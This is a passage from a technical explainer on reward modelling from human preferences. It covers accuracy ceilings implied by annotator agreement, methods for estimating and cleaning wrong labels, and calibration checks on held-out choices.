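| Unanimous or random | Everyone agrees on 45% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest | 73% | 0.38 |

The "unanimous or random" dataset has the lowest accuracy ceiling but also the lowest log loss. A perfect predictor gives the preferred response 100 percent on the unanimous pairs, where its loss is zero, and gives each response 50 percent on the others. If every pair has the same split, the predictor can never give a response 100 percent, so it has a moderate loss on every pair.

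The three datasets also require different reward models. Under equal splits, a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model gives every pair a reward gap of about 1.6. In the "unanimous or random" dataset, it should give the random pairs a gap of zero and the unanimous pairs as large a gap as possible. A reward model that is 73 percent accurate would reach the ceiling on the "unanimous or random" dataset but fall 11 percentage points below it on the dataset with equal splits.

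### Using extra votes to tell the datasets apart

Adding voters makes a label more reliable only if people lean toward the same response. When 84 percent of people prefer A, one annotator will sometimes pick B, but a majority of three will rarely do so. When people choose at random, a majority of three is as random as one person. Majority labels should therefore match a further person's choice more often than single labels do if every pair has the same 84–16 split, but no more often in the "unanimous or random" dataset. If one person's margin is m, a majority of three has a margin of (3m − m³)/2, so it matches a further person with probability 1/2 + (3m² − m⁴)/4.

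Stiennon and colleagues had three or more labels for a small part of their summarisation data. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. They also measured how well groups of at least three labelers predicted other people's choices between summaries from two supervised models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The table compares these results with the predictions for a majority of three.

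| Whose choice the labels had to match | One labeler | Majority | Predicted by equal splits | Predicted by smooth mix | Predicted by unanimous or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, training data | 72% | 77% | 78% | 75% | 72% |
| Other labelers, smaller model | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 74% | 72% | 69% |
| Researchers, smaller model | 77.7% ± 2.1 | 84.4% ± 3.3 | 84% | 81% | 78% |
| Other labelers, larger model | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 77% | 74% | 71% |

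The majority did better in all four comparisons, so the "unanimous or random" dataset probably doesn't describe these labels. The evidence is too imprecise to choose between equal splits and a smooth mix. The margins are one standard error, and assuming independent errors, only the 5.8-point gain among labelers on the smaller model's summaries exceeds two standard errors. The 77 percent figure has no published margin. Some groups also had more than three members, which would raise the predictions for equal splits and the smooth mix. The predictions also treat researchers and labelers as one population, although on the smaller model's summaries labelers agreed with researchers more often than with each other.

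Five votes per pair give a sharper test. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked two groups of five professional designers to compare images from four text-to-image models on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. Over 4,320 pairs of images, 17.3 percent of the votes were unanimous, 36.1 percent split four to one and 46.6 percent split three to two. Any two designers therefore agreed 57.6 percent of the time. Each kind of dataset with that agreement rate predicts a different pattern of votes:

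| Vote | Observed | Equal splits | Smooth mix | Unanimous or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 20.5% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 35.8% | 26.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 46.8% | 53.0% |

The smooth mix comes within half a point of every figure. Equal splits do slightly worse, and the "unanimous or random" dataset misses by up to ten points. Designers judging images may differ from annotators judging chat responses, but a smooth mix is also the most natural assumption for text, since some pairs are close and others are not. If the InstructGPT data resemble the smooth mix, their accuracy ceiling is about 80 percent.

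### Why a model can beat the agreement rate

An agreement rate is easily mistaken for a ceiling on model accuracy, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4 percent of the time. The paper calls this rate a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. It concludes that its own model, at 65.7 percent accuracy, has closed most of the gap and that ambiguous examples cause most of the remaining errors.

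But 71.4 percent is the lowest the ceiling could be. Against a single expert's choice, it could be as high as 82.7 percent, and it would be near 79 percent if noise levels varied smoothly across comparisons. If the test labels are majority votes of the three experts, the ceiling could be as high as 92 percent. So the model may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

A model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate because the variability of both people lowers their agreement, while only the variability of the person being predicted lowers the model's accuracy. If 80 percent of people prefer A on every pair, two people agree 68 percent of the time, but a model that always picks A matches 80 percent of choices. For the same reason, the groups of labelers in the summarisation study predicted other labelers' choices better than one labeler could.

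A reward model can gain this advantage even if each pair has only one label, because it learns from many similar pairs judged by different people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites an earlier example, a 1970 study by Goldberg in which simple models trained to imitate experts' predictions were more accurate than the experts.

Xu and colleagues bound how often annotators are right, rather than how well their choices can be imitated. They assume each item has a correct label that nobody has observed. If an annotator is more likely to be right when another is right, the annotators' average accuracy is at most about the square root of their agreement rate. An agreement rate of 72.6 percent gives a limit of 85.2 percent. This is slightly looser than the 83.6 percent in the table above because it does not use the fact that two wrong annotators always agree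 when there are only two options.

They also prove that a model's agreement with the majority vote is a lower limit on its accuracy against the correct label. The proof assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake. A reward model trained on the same annotators' choices may not meet this condition, because it can learn their shared mistakes. Bai and colleagues found a possible example when they tested their reward model on separate comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model was 86 percent accurate, compared with a reported human average of 75 percent. In its three most confident errors, however, it preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading response to an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers themselves had written the misleading response in the worst of these errors, so the model may also have failed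 because the text was unlike its training data.

### How close reward models come to the ceiling

Early reward models' accuracy was about the same as their annotators' agreement rates. The table compares the models' accuracy with the possible range of the accuracy ceiling. For Anthropic, it uses the agreement rate between crowdworkers and researchers because that is the available figure.

| Choices the model had to predict | Model's accuracy | Human agreement | Possible accuracy ceiling |
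|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, responses from early models | 74% | About 63% | 63% to 75.5% |
| InstructGPT, labelers who supplied training data | 72.4% ± 0.4 | 72.6% | 72.6% to 83.6% |
| InstructGPT, labelers left out of training | 69.6% ± 0.9 | 72.6% | 72.6% to 83.6% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, smaller model's summaries | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 68.6% | 68.6% to 80.5% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, larger model's summaries | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 70.8% | 70.8% to 82.2% |

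The InstructGPT figures come from cross-validation, in which OpenAI split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower for the held-out group than for the labelers used in training, so a small part of what the models learned was specific to them. Even for those labelers, the accuracy of 72.4 percent would be about 8 points below the ceiling if people's preferences follow a smooth mix.

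Stiennon and colleagues had independent evidence that their models were below the ceiling. Doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points, which would not have happened if the models were already at the ceiling. Groups of labelers also correctly predicted other labelers' choices 74.4 percent of the time on the smaller model's summaries, which is direct evidence that a better predictor than the reward model was possible. But the margins of error are wide, so the true difference may be small.

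Comparing Anthropic's 74 percent with an upper limit of 75.5 percent gives only weak evidence that its model is nearly as accurate as possible. The agreement rate has a 5-point margin of error, so the upper limit could be anywhere from 70 to 80 percent, and the comparisons used to measure that rate may have been unusually hard. The rate also measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. If the two groups have different standards, crowdworkers may agree with each other more than 63 percent of the time, which would raise the upper limit for a model trained to predict crowdworkers.

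Bai and colleagues also tested their model on progressively better responses. It was 74 percent accurate on responses from early models, 70 percent on responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67 percent on responses from models trained with RLHF. They considered two explanations for the drop. The ceiling on accuracy may have fallen because people find it harder to choose between two good responses, or the model may have seen too few good responses to learn the differences between them. Repeated labels for each group would help distinguish these explanations. If agreement fell along with accuracy, the harder choices could account for the drop.

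More recent results use votes from Chatbot Arena. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a test set of 16,038 pairs with votes from 6,120 people. It excludes ties when calculating accuracy. On this set, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports scores of 59 to 64 percent for earlier open reward models and 67.7 percent for GPT-4o acting as a judge. Its best models, which are Bradley-Terry models with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.3 and 79.8 percent.

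These pairs have only one vote each, so we can't calculate their agreement rate directly, but a model's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. If a model has accuracy A, people would agree at least (1 + (2A − 1)²)/2 of the time, because a lower agreement rate would put the accuracy ceiling below A. An accuracy of 79.8 percent therefore implies an agreement rate of at least 68 percent on the decided pairs. It also shows that the earlier open models, with accuracies of 59 to 64 percent, were at least 15 points below what was possible, so disagreement among voters explains only part of their errors.

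This reasoning holds only if the model was not trained on the test votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* draws its training pairs from more than 40 public sources, which could include some of the same Arena votes. Any overlap would let a model memorize individual choices and could raise its score above the true ceiling.

*DualEval* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models, gives similar results on a smaller sample of decided Arena votes. A proprietary reward model predicted 74 percent of choices on coding prompts, 74 percent on general prompts and 88 percent on mathematics. A public reward model predicted 57, 60 and 71 percent. A single ceiling for all prompts would hide these differences between prompt types. The mathematics figures come from only 120 pairs, but higher accuracy there is plausible because a wrong answer gives most voters a clear reason to prefer the other response.

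### Comparing one annotator with the rest

A leave-one-out baseline measures how well one person predicts the majority choice of the other annotators. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. They compared each annotator with the most common choice of the other three, and compared automated judges with those same choices.

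People matched the other three 67.0 percent of the time. A language model judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, matched them 66.2 percent of the time, or 67.9 percent when it also saw a human-written answer. A composite method that used the best technique for each type of task reached 69.4 percent. Lyu and colleagues chose those techniques using the same annotations, so this figure is probably a little too high. The human rate ranged from 59.5 percent on open questions to 74.3 percent on reasoning about numerical data.

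A good model should be able to beat the 67 percent, because the choices of each left-out person are themselves noisy. Ignoring ties, a perfect predictor would match the majority choice of three people 84 percent of the time if people split in the same proportion on every comparison, about 79 percent if the split varied smoothly between comparisons, and 67 percent if people were either unanimous or choosing at random. A model that does as well as a human on this measure can therefore still be 10 or more points below a perfect predictor.

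Each annotator's vote must be compared with the majority of the other annotators' votes. Zhu and colleagues report a leave-one-out score of 74.1 percent for their designers, but they calculate it by dividing the larger number of votes by five, which gives 60 percent for a three-to-two vote. If one of the three majority voters is left out, the other four split evenly. If one of the two minority voters is left out, that person disagrees with the majority of the other four. Counting an even split as half a match, the correct score for a three-to-two vote is 30 percent. Five people tossing coins would score 69 percent on average by the published formula and 50 percent by the corrected one.

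The designers' corrected score is about 60 percent, compared with the published 74.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues trained a small reward model that reached 61.1 percent, which is well below the published score but close to the corrected one. If preferences follow the smooth mix that fits the designers' votes so well, a sixth designer would match the five-person majority about 61 percent of the time, and a perfect predictor would match it about 76 percent of the time. The model would then be about as accurate as an individual designer, but about 15 points below the best possible score for predicting what designers as a group prefer.

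### How filtered test sets raise accuracy

Accuracy also depends on which labels remain in the test set. With the InstructGPT agreement rate of 72.6 percent, the same people and the same pairs could give any of these ceilings:

| Test labels | Equal splits | Smooth mix | Unanimous or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choice on every pair | 84% | 80% | 73% |
| Majority of three on every pair | 93% | 86% | 73% |
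| Only pairs on which three people agreed | 99% | 96% | 88% |

Requiring three people to agree would remove 41 percent of the pairs and raise the accuracy ceiling by 15 or 16 points. A reward model that scores 85 percent on the filtered test set may be further from its ceiling than one that scores 75 percent on unfiltered choices.

Filtering by how strongly one annotator preferred a response has a similar effect. Meta asked annotators to rate the strength of each preference when it collected data for its Llama 2 chat models. Its helpfulness reward model was correct on 63.2 percent of helpfulness test pairs overall, but its accuracy varied greatly with the rating:

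| Annotator's stated preference | Accuracy of the helpfulness model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

The same model would have scored more than 17 points higher in accuracy if only the strongest preferences had been published. It predicted the weakest preferences only slightly better than chance. This is further evidence against the assumption that annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, which would make every pair equally hard to predict. But the annotators rated the strength of their own preferences, so a strong rating may reflect a careful annotator as well as a clear difference between the responses.

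Keeping only the pairs with a clear majority can create an apparent consensus where there is almost none. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) tests automatic measures of speech quality against listeners' preferences. For clips from commercial text-to-speech systems, it gives a human ceiling of 76.4 percent, the share of listeners who agreed with the majority on pairs that had a clear majority. But when the researchers randomly split the fifteen listeners for each pair into two groups, the groups' majority choices matched only 53 percent of the time. Chance could produce about the same ceiling, because if fifteen people voted on each pair by tossing coins and a researcher kept only the pairs with at least eleven matching votes, 76 percent of the remaining votes would agree with the majority.

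## Estimating how many labels are wrong

A label is wrong, and not just a minority preference, if the annotator misread, misclicked or missed an error and would have chosen the other response after a careful look. Datasets don't record that careful choice, so researchers estimate the number of wrong labels by comparing each label with a substitute, usually the prediction of a model trained on the same data.

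Labels often conflict with a reward model's predictions even when nobody makes a mistake. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to score the responses in 300,000 pairs, then drew each pair's label at random using the Bradley-Terry win probability. The lower-scored response won in 33.6 percent of pairs, so a method that treats every such win as an error would find 34 percent label noise in data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Two annotators simulated this way would agree on between 55 and 66 percent of pairs, which is near the low end of the rates for real annotators.

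### Ensembles of reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's reward and averaged the result across the ten models. A negative average means that the models scored the rejected response higher on average.

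About 25 percent of the training pairs had a negative average gap, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though all ten had trained on those labels. One pair, on a question about how to study for a test, had an average gap of −5.9, which gives the response the annotator chose a 0.3 percent probability of winning. In a pair with a gap close to zero, the user wanted a running routine and both responses asked a follow-up question. In a pair with a gap of 9.2, the user asked for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refused while the rejected one supplied an address.

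To check the method, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by average gap and had GPT-4 label them:

| Validation pairs | GPT-4 made the same choice as the annotator |
|---|---|
| 500 with the lowest average gap | 16.4% |
| Average gap near zero | 54.4% |
| 500 with the highest average gap | 95.6% |

The average gap clearly predicts whether GPT-4 agrees with the annotator, but this does not show that the labels in the first row are mistakes. If GPT-4 chose like a typical annotator, about 84 percent of people would prefer the response the annotator rejected. The annotator may have made a mistake, or may belong to the other 16 percent. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward models' biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

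Ordinary disagreement could account for the ensemble's whole 25 percent. Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed on about 63 percent of the pairs that both judged, which implies that at least 24.5 percent of choices go against the majority. Anthropic's reward model was 74 percent accurate on responses from early models, so it scored the rejected response higher in about 26 percent of those pairs. The ensemble's figure is essentially its error rate on the training data, and it is weak evidence of how many of those errors are the annotators' fault.

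Wang and colleagues also divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by average gap and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two got about half the pairs right. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups turned them into useful training data. Wang and colleagues took this as confirmation that the labels were wrong, but labels that accurately recorded a minority view would give the same result. Sorting by average gap puts the choices that go against the general pattern into the lowest groups, and a model trained only on those choices learns the opposite pattern.

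An ensemble can also miss real mistakes. Each model trains on the labels it later checks, so it may have memorised some of the wrong ones. Ten models trained on the same data also learn the same systematic errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people. Training each model on part of the data and checking only the remaining pairs prevents the models from memorising the labels they check, but they still learn the same systematic errors.

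### Automatic flagging with Cleanlab

Cleanlab is a software library that finds suspect labels by confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest. Rotate the parts until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each label, average the predicted probability of that label over the items that carry it. This average becomes the label's threshold.
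3. Find the items whose predicted probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold.
4. Use the number of such items to estimate how often each label is wrong, and flag the most suspicious items.

For example, suppose items labeled "bad" have an average predicted probability of 70 percent of being bad. An item labeled "good" counts as a probable error if its predicted probability of being bad is 75 percent, but not if it is 60 percent. Using the average as the threshold adjusts for classifiers that are generally too confident or too cautious about one label.

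Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied Cleanlab to five datasets:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
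| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These figures are shares of samples, not of comparisons. Pan and colleagues define a sample as one prompt with one response and its own label. The HH-RLHF training set contains 160,800 comparisons, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so Cleanlab seems to have checked each response separately. Presumably the chosen response was labeled good and the rejected one bad, but Pan and colleagues don't explain how they split the comparisons.

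A response can be good and still lose to a better one. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt deserve scores of 5 and 3, two responses to a hard prompt deserve 1 and −1, and annotators choose the better response both times. A classifier that sees one response at a time and counts every score above 2 as good would rate the losing response to the easy prompt as good and the winning response to the hard prompt as bad. It would contradict two of the four labels, so the estimated noise would be 50 percent even though both comparisons are correct. A Bradley-Terry reward model avoids this problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

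The figure for SHP, which consists of pairs of Reddit comments, is close to what Cleanlab would report if it were almost impossible to tell from a single comment whether it had won. The three datasets with low figures came with ratings of individual responses, which Pan and colleagues split into high and low at a cut-off calculated from each dataset's ratings. Those labels suit a classifier that is given one response at a time. The difference between 4 percent for HelpSteer and 39 percent for HH-RLHF is therefore weak evidence of which annotators were more careful.

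Even if each sample were a whole comparison, Cleanlab would measure how predictable the labels are. An annotator who always prefers the longer response is easy to predict, so Cleanlab would flag few of their labels. Confident learning also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the correct label, not on the particular item. Pan and colleagues themselves argue that this is unrealistic for preference data, because people make more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts.

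### Adding errors on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a random 30 percent of the training labels in four datasets and measured how much of their reward models' held-out accuracy remained:

| Training data | Built on Opt-350m | Built on TinyLlama-1B | Built on Llama2-7B | Built on Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
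| LMSYS (Arena votes) | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are extremely robust to noise. But the percentages of accuracy retained overstate this robustness, because random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. If a model starts at 70 percent accuracy and keeps 78.9 percent of that, it falls to 55 percent, so it loses about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. A model that keeps 95 percent of the same starting accuracy falls to 66.5 percent and loses less than a fifth of its advantage.

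Random flips leave most rankings intact because they affect both responses equally. If a share p of people prefer A and a random 30 percent of labels are reversed, A wins with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This moves every win rate closer to 50 percent without pushing it across:

| A's win rate | Reward gap | Win rate after 30% random flips | Reward gap after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
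| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 70% | 0.83 |

With unlimited data, a reward model trained on the flipped labels would rank every pair as before. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues found that their models' predicted win probabilities moved towards 50 percent as they added flips. The models' loss of accuracy comes from having limited data. The flips reduce A's lead over B to 40 percent of its original size, so detecting a small lead takes about six times as many labels.

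This experiment measures how well training tolerates extra errors, not how many errors the dataset contained at the start. Predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS moved more quickly towards 50 percent than the others did, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have more noise to begin with. But weaker preferences between the two responses would have the same effect. They also found that the responses in an HH-RLHF pair are often much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, so people may have had less reason to prefer one.

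Systematic errors can reverse rankings. Suppose 30 percent of all labels are wrong, and all the errors are on pairs where the worse response is longer and sounds more confident. Most labels on such pairs may then favour the worse response, and more data of the same kind would make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested errors of this type by using features such as response length to decide which labels to reverse in UltraFeedback. They then trained a small language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Accuracy was 68.2 percent on the unaltered data and 55.4 percent with 30 percent of labels reversed. The model kept 81 percent of its accuracy, whereas the models in Shen and colleagues' experiment kept 93 to 95 percent on the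 same dataset. This suggests that patterned errors reduce accuracy considerably more than random ones, although the comparison is rough because the training methods differ and the unaltered run used more pairs.

### A constant chance of error

If people answer at random at a constant rate, which Christiano and colleagues set at 10 percent, the better response's win rate levels off below 100 percent, and the logistic curve cannot reproduce this. With e as the chance of a random answer, the formula becomes

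P(A over B) = (1 − e) / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))) + e/2

Half of all random answers match the choice the person would have made anyway, so a 10 percent chance of a random answer is equivalent to a 5 percent flip rate. A label counts as flipped if it differs from the choice that the Bradley-Terry formula generates.

| Reward gap | Bradley-Terry | 10% random answers | 30% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
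| 1 | 73% | 71% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 95% | 85% |

Rescaling the scores does not make the Bradley-Terry curve fit data that include random answers. If people answer at random 10 percent of the time, they choose the higher-scoring response 93 percent of the time at a score gap of 4. Shrinking all the gaps by about a third makes the curve match that rate, but it then predicts 66 percent at a gap of 1, where the observed rate is 71 percent, and 99.5 percent at a gap of 8, where the observed rate is 95 percent.

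This levelling off is hard to see unless the same responses appear in several comparisons. When each response appears in only one pair, a Bradley-Terry model can fit a 95 percent win rate by assigning a gap of 2.9. But suppose A is far better than B, B is far better than C, and misclicks limit every win rate to 95 percent. The model adds the two gaps and predicts that A beats C 99.7 percent of the time, while the true rate is still 95 percent.

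The constant also changes training. Under the plain formula, a label that contradicts a score gap of 8 adds 8 nats to the log loss, so a few misclicks on obvious pairs can change the scores a lot. When the formula includes a 10 percent chance of a random answer, the same label adds 3 nats.

Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they set the chance of a random answer at 10 percent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead fitted this constant to the training data, with cross-validation. Fitting it requires many pairs with wide score gaps. When the gaps are small, a 10 percent chance of random answers looks almost the same as scores that are all 10 percent closer together, so the data cannot separate occasional carelessness from generally weaker preferences.

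*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, simulates a teacher with both kinds of inconsistency. The teacher first chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with an adjustable degree of consistency, and then reverses the choice with a fixed probability. Experimenters know both settings, so they can test whether a method recovers them. They can't do this test with human labels because nobody knows the true values.

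### Errors that depend on the pair

A constant rate of random answers treats a misclick on two short jokes as being as likely as a missed error in a long proof. Xu and colleagues instead give each pair its own flip rate, ε. If p is the probability that an annotator's true preference is A, the recorded label favours A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A logistic regression predicts each pair's flip rate ε from the two responses' lengths, their estimated rewards, and how predictable their wording is to a language model. Training alternates between this regression and the main model. A pair with a predicted flip rate of 50 percent has no influence on the main model. Above 50 percent, training treats the label as reversed and pushes the main model towards the response the annotator rejected.

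The table compares the method's accuracy on UltraFeedback with that of ordinary DPO and of two methods that assume a constant flip rate:

| Labels reversed on purpose | Ordinary DPO | Better of two constant-rate methods | Flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 70.8% |

Modelling each pair's flip rate works very well when the errors follow a pattern the regression can learn. Xu and colleagues planted errors with such a pattern, based on the same kinds of features their method uses. On the unaltered UltraFeedback data, the advantage in accuracy was much smaller, and a language model judge preferred the trained models' responses no more often than those from ordinary DPO. UltraFeedback's labels also came from a language model, so this result is weak evidence about human mistakes.

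A harder problem is that many combinations of p and ε fit the same labels. If 66 percent of recorded choices favour A, then 66 percent of people may prefer A and make no mistakes, 90 percent may prefer A with a flip rate of 30 percent, or 10 percent may prefer A with a flip rate of 70 percent. Xu and colleagues prove that their regression finds the right flip rates, but only if the model already predicts people's true preferences correctly. In practice, choosing between these combinations depends on the assumption that flip rates follow length and similar features, and a real preference for short answers could be misread as a tendency to make mistakes on long ones.

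In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a similar limit for a model in which annotators sometimes miss differences that matter. Under this model, ordinary comparison labels cannot in general separate the value of a response from the attention it received, however many labels a team collects. For example, people may split evenly on a pair because the responses are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few people spot. The Bradley-Terry model gives the pair a gap near zero in either case. Other measurements, such as response times, might help. In a dataset of perceptual judgements, response times carried information about the size of the gap that single labels lacked.

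Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to notice. After 100 comparisons of each pair, the results might look like this:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 55 to 45 |
| A against C | A wins 55 to 45 |
| B against C | B wins 90 to 10 |

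A wins 110 of its comparisons and B wins 135. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, items with more total wins get higher fitted Bradley-Terry scores, so B ranks first. The majority did not choose wrongly in any pair, so searching for wrong labels would not explain why B ranks first. Xing constructs an example with the same pattern.

### Does removing suspect labels help?

The clearest evidence against cleaning is OpenAI's summarisation study, where dropping low-confidence labels or less reliable labelers did not improve the reward models. This can happen because even unreliable labels carry some information. A label that picks the better response 60 percent of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information about which response is better, compared with 0.53 bits for a label that is right 90 percent of the time. Deleting the weaker label therefore loses information, unless its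 errors follow a pattern.

Wang and colleagues report more favourable results for HH-RLHF. They reversed or softened the labels that their ensemble contradicted, then tested the new reward models on three versions of the validation set: one with the original human labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. Models trained on corrected labels performed steadily on all three, but models trained without correction did better on the original human labels.

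Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise. Purely random mistakes cannot be the reason, because memorising them in the training set does not help a model predict new ones in the validation set. The uncorrected models must have learned a pattern in human choices that the correction removed. That pattern could be a shared mistake, such as overlooking factual errors, or a real preference that GPT-4's judgements do not reflect. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the language models trained with each reward model. It favoured those trained with the improved reward models, clearly on harmful prompts and less clearly on helpful ones. Using a GPT-4 model as the judge again favours any correction that brings the labels closer to GPT-4's own judgements.

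A newer benchmark of cleaning methods, *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), found that smaller, cleaner datasets can produce better models than larger, noisier ones, and that removing suspect labels works better than reversing them. Reversal is riskier because it turns every correct label flagged by mistake into an error, while removal only loses it. In the ensemble's results, GPT-4 disagreed with 84 percent of the labels that had the lowest average gaps, so reversing those would mostly bring them into line with its choices. Near a gap of zero, it disagreed with only 46 percent, so reversing those labels would slightly reduce agreement with GPT-4.

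The benchmark had no verified labels, so it compared cleaning methods by how well models trained on the cleaned data performed. This shows whether cleaning helped, but not whether the removed labels were wrong. Removing honest but unusual preferences could also raise a model's score if the evaluation favors majority preferences.

Rechecking a sample of labels gives a more direct estimate. A team can draw random pairs from both the flagged and the unflagged labels and ask the original annotators to judge them again, with more time and with any factual errors pointed out. Suppose a method flags 25 percent of labels, and annotators retract 40 percent of the flagged choices and 4 percent of the others. The estimated share of wrong labels is then 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 4, or 13 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points if each group has 300 rechecked pairs. Counting every flagged label as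 wrong would give 25 percent, and rechecking only the flagged labels would give 10 percent.

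## Checking predicted win rates against held-out choices

A reward model can predict choices well without separating wrong labels from honest minority views. Its win probabilities only have to match how often people make each choice, whatever their reasons for disagreeing. Checking this match takes only one label per pair, so almost any preference dataset will work.

### The procedure

1. Before training, hold out whole prompts with all their pairs.
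2. Put the two responses in each held-out pair in random order.
3. Pass the reward gap through the logistic function to get the first response's win probability.
4. Sort the pairs into bins by win probability. For each bin, plot how often the first response won against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.
5. Calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the log loss and the Brier score.

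Holding out single pairs instead of whole prompts can leak held-out choices into the training data. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, a conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the response a crowdworker picks becomes part of the next prompt. If an earlier comparison is held out but a later one is in the training set, the later prompt includes the winning response. Holding out whole conversations prevents this.

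The check also needs more pairs than an accuracy test because it splits them into bins. Bai and colleagues normally tested on 5 percent of their roughly 140,000 comparisons, or about 7,000 pairs, but held out 35 percent, or about 49,000, to measure calibration.

The ECE averages the distance between prediction and outcome over the bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed win rate − average prediction|

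The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted win probability and the outcome, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. A 70 percent prediction adds 0.09 to the total before averaging if the response wins and 0.49 if it loses. A model that always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less than the log loss does. A response that loses despite a 99.9 percent prediction adds about 1.0 to the Brier total and about 6.9 nats to the log loss total.

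### Why the order of the responses matters

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, and Shen and colleagues point out that this order invalidates the calibration check. If the first response is always the winner, the observed win rate is 100 percent in every bin. Only a model that predicts every winner with certainty could then have an ECE of zero.

Suppose that in every pair 70 percent of people prefer the same response, and the model predicts exactly that. If the two responses are listed in random order, the model's ECE is zero apart from sampling error. If the chosen response is always listed first, the model gives the first response a 70 percent chance of winning in seven pairs out of ten and a 30 percent chance in the other three, for an average of 58 percent. Because the first response always wins, the ECE is 42 percentage points even though the model's predictions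 are correct.

Shen and colleagues enter each pair twice, once in each order, instead of randomising the order. They count one copy as a win and the other as a loss. This gives the same ECE as an earlier method that counts how often the higher-scoring response won, but the plot covers predictions from 0 to 100 percent instead of only 50 to 100. The lower half of the plot mirrors the upper half, so 1,000 pairs still provide 1,000 observations, and margins of error should be based on that number.

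Both methods average out any tendency to prefer a response for its position on the screen. A team that recorded the original display order can test separately whether the response shown second wins more often than the model predicts.

### A worked example

The counts in this example are invented. A reward model has scored 1,000 held-out pairs, and the table shows how often the higher-scoring response, the favourite, won:

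| Predicted chance that the favourite wins | Average prediction | Pairs | Favourite won | Observed win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 300 | 159 | 53% | 2 points |
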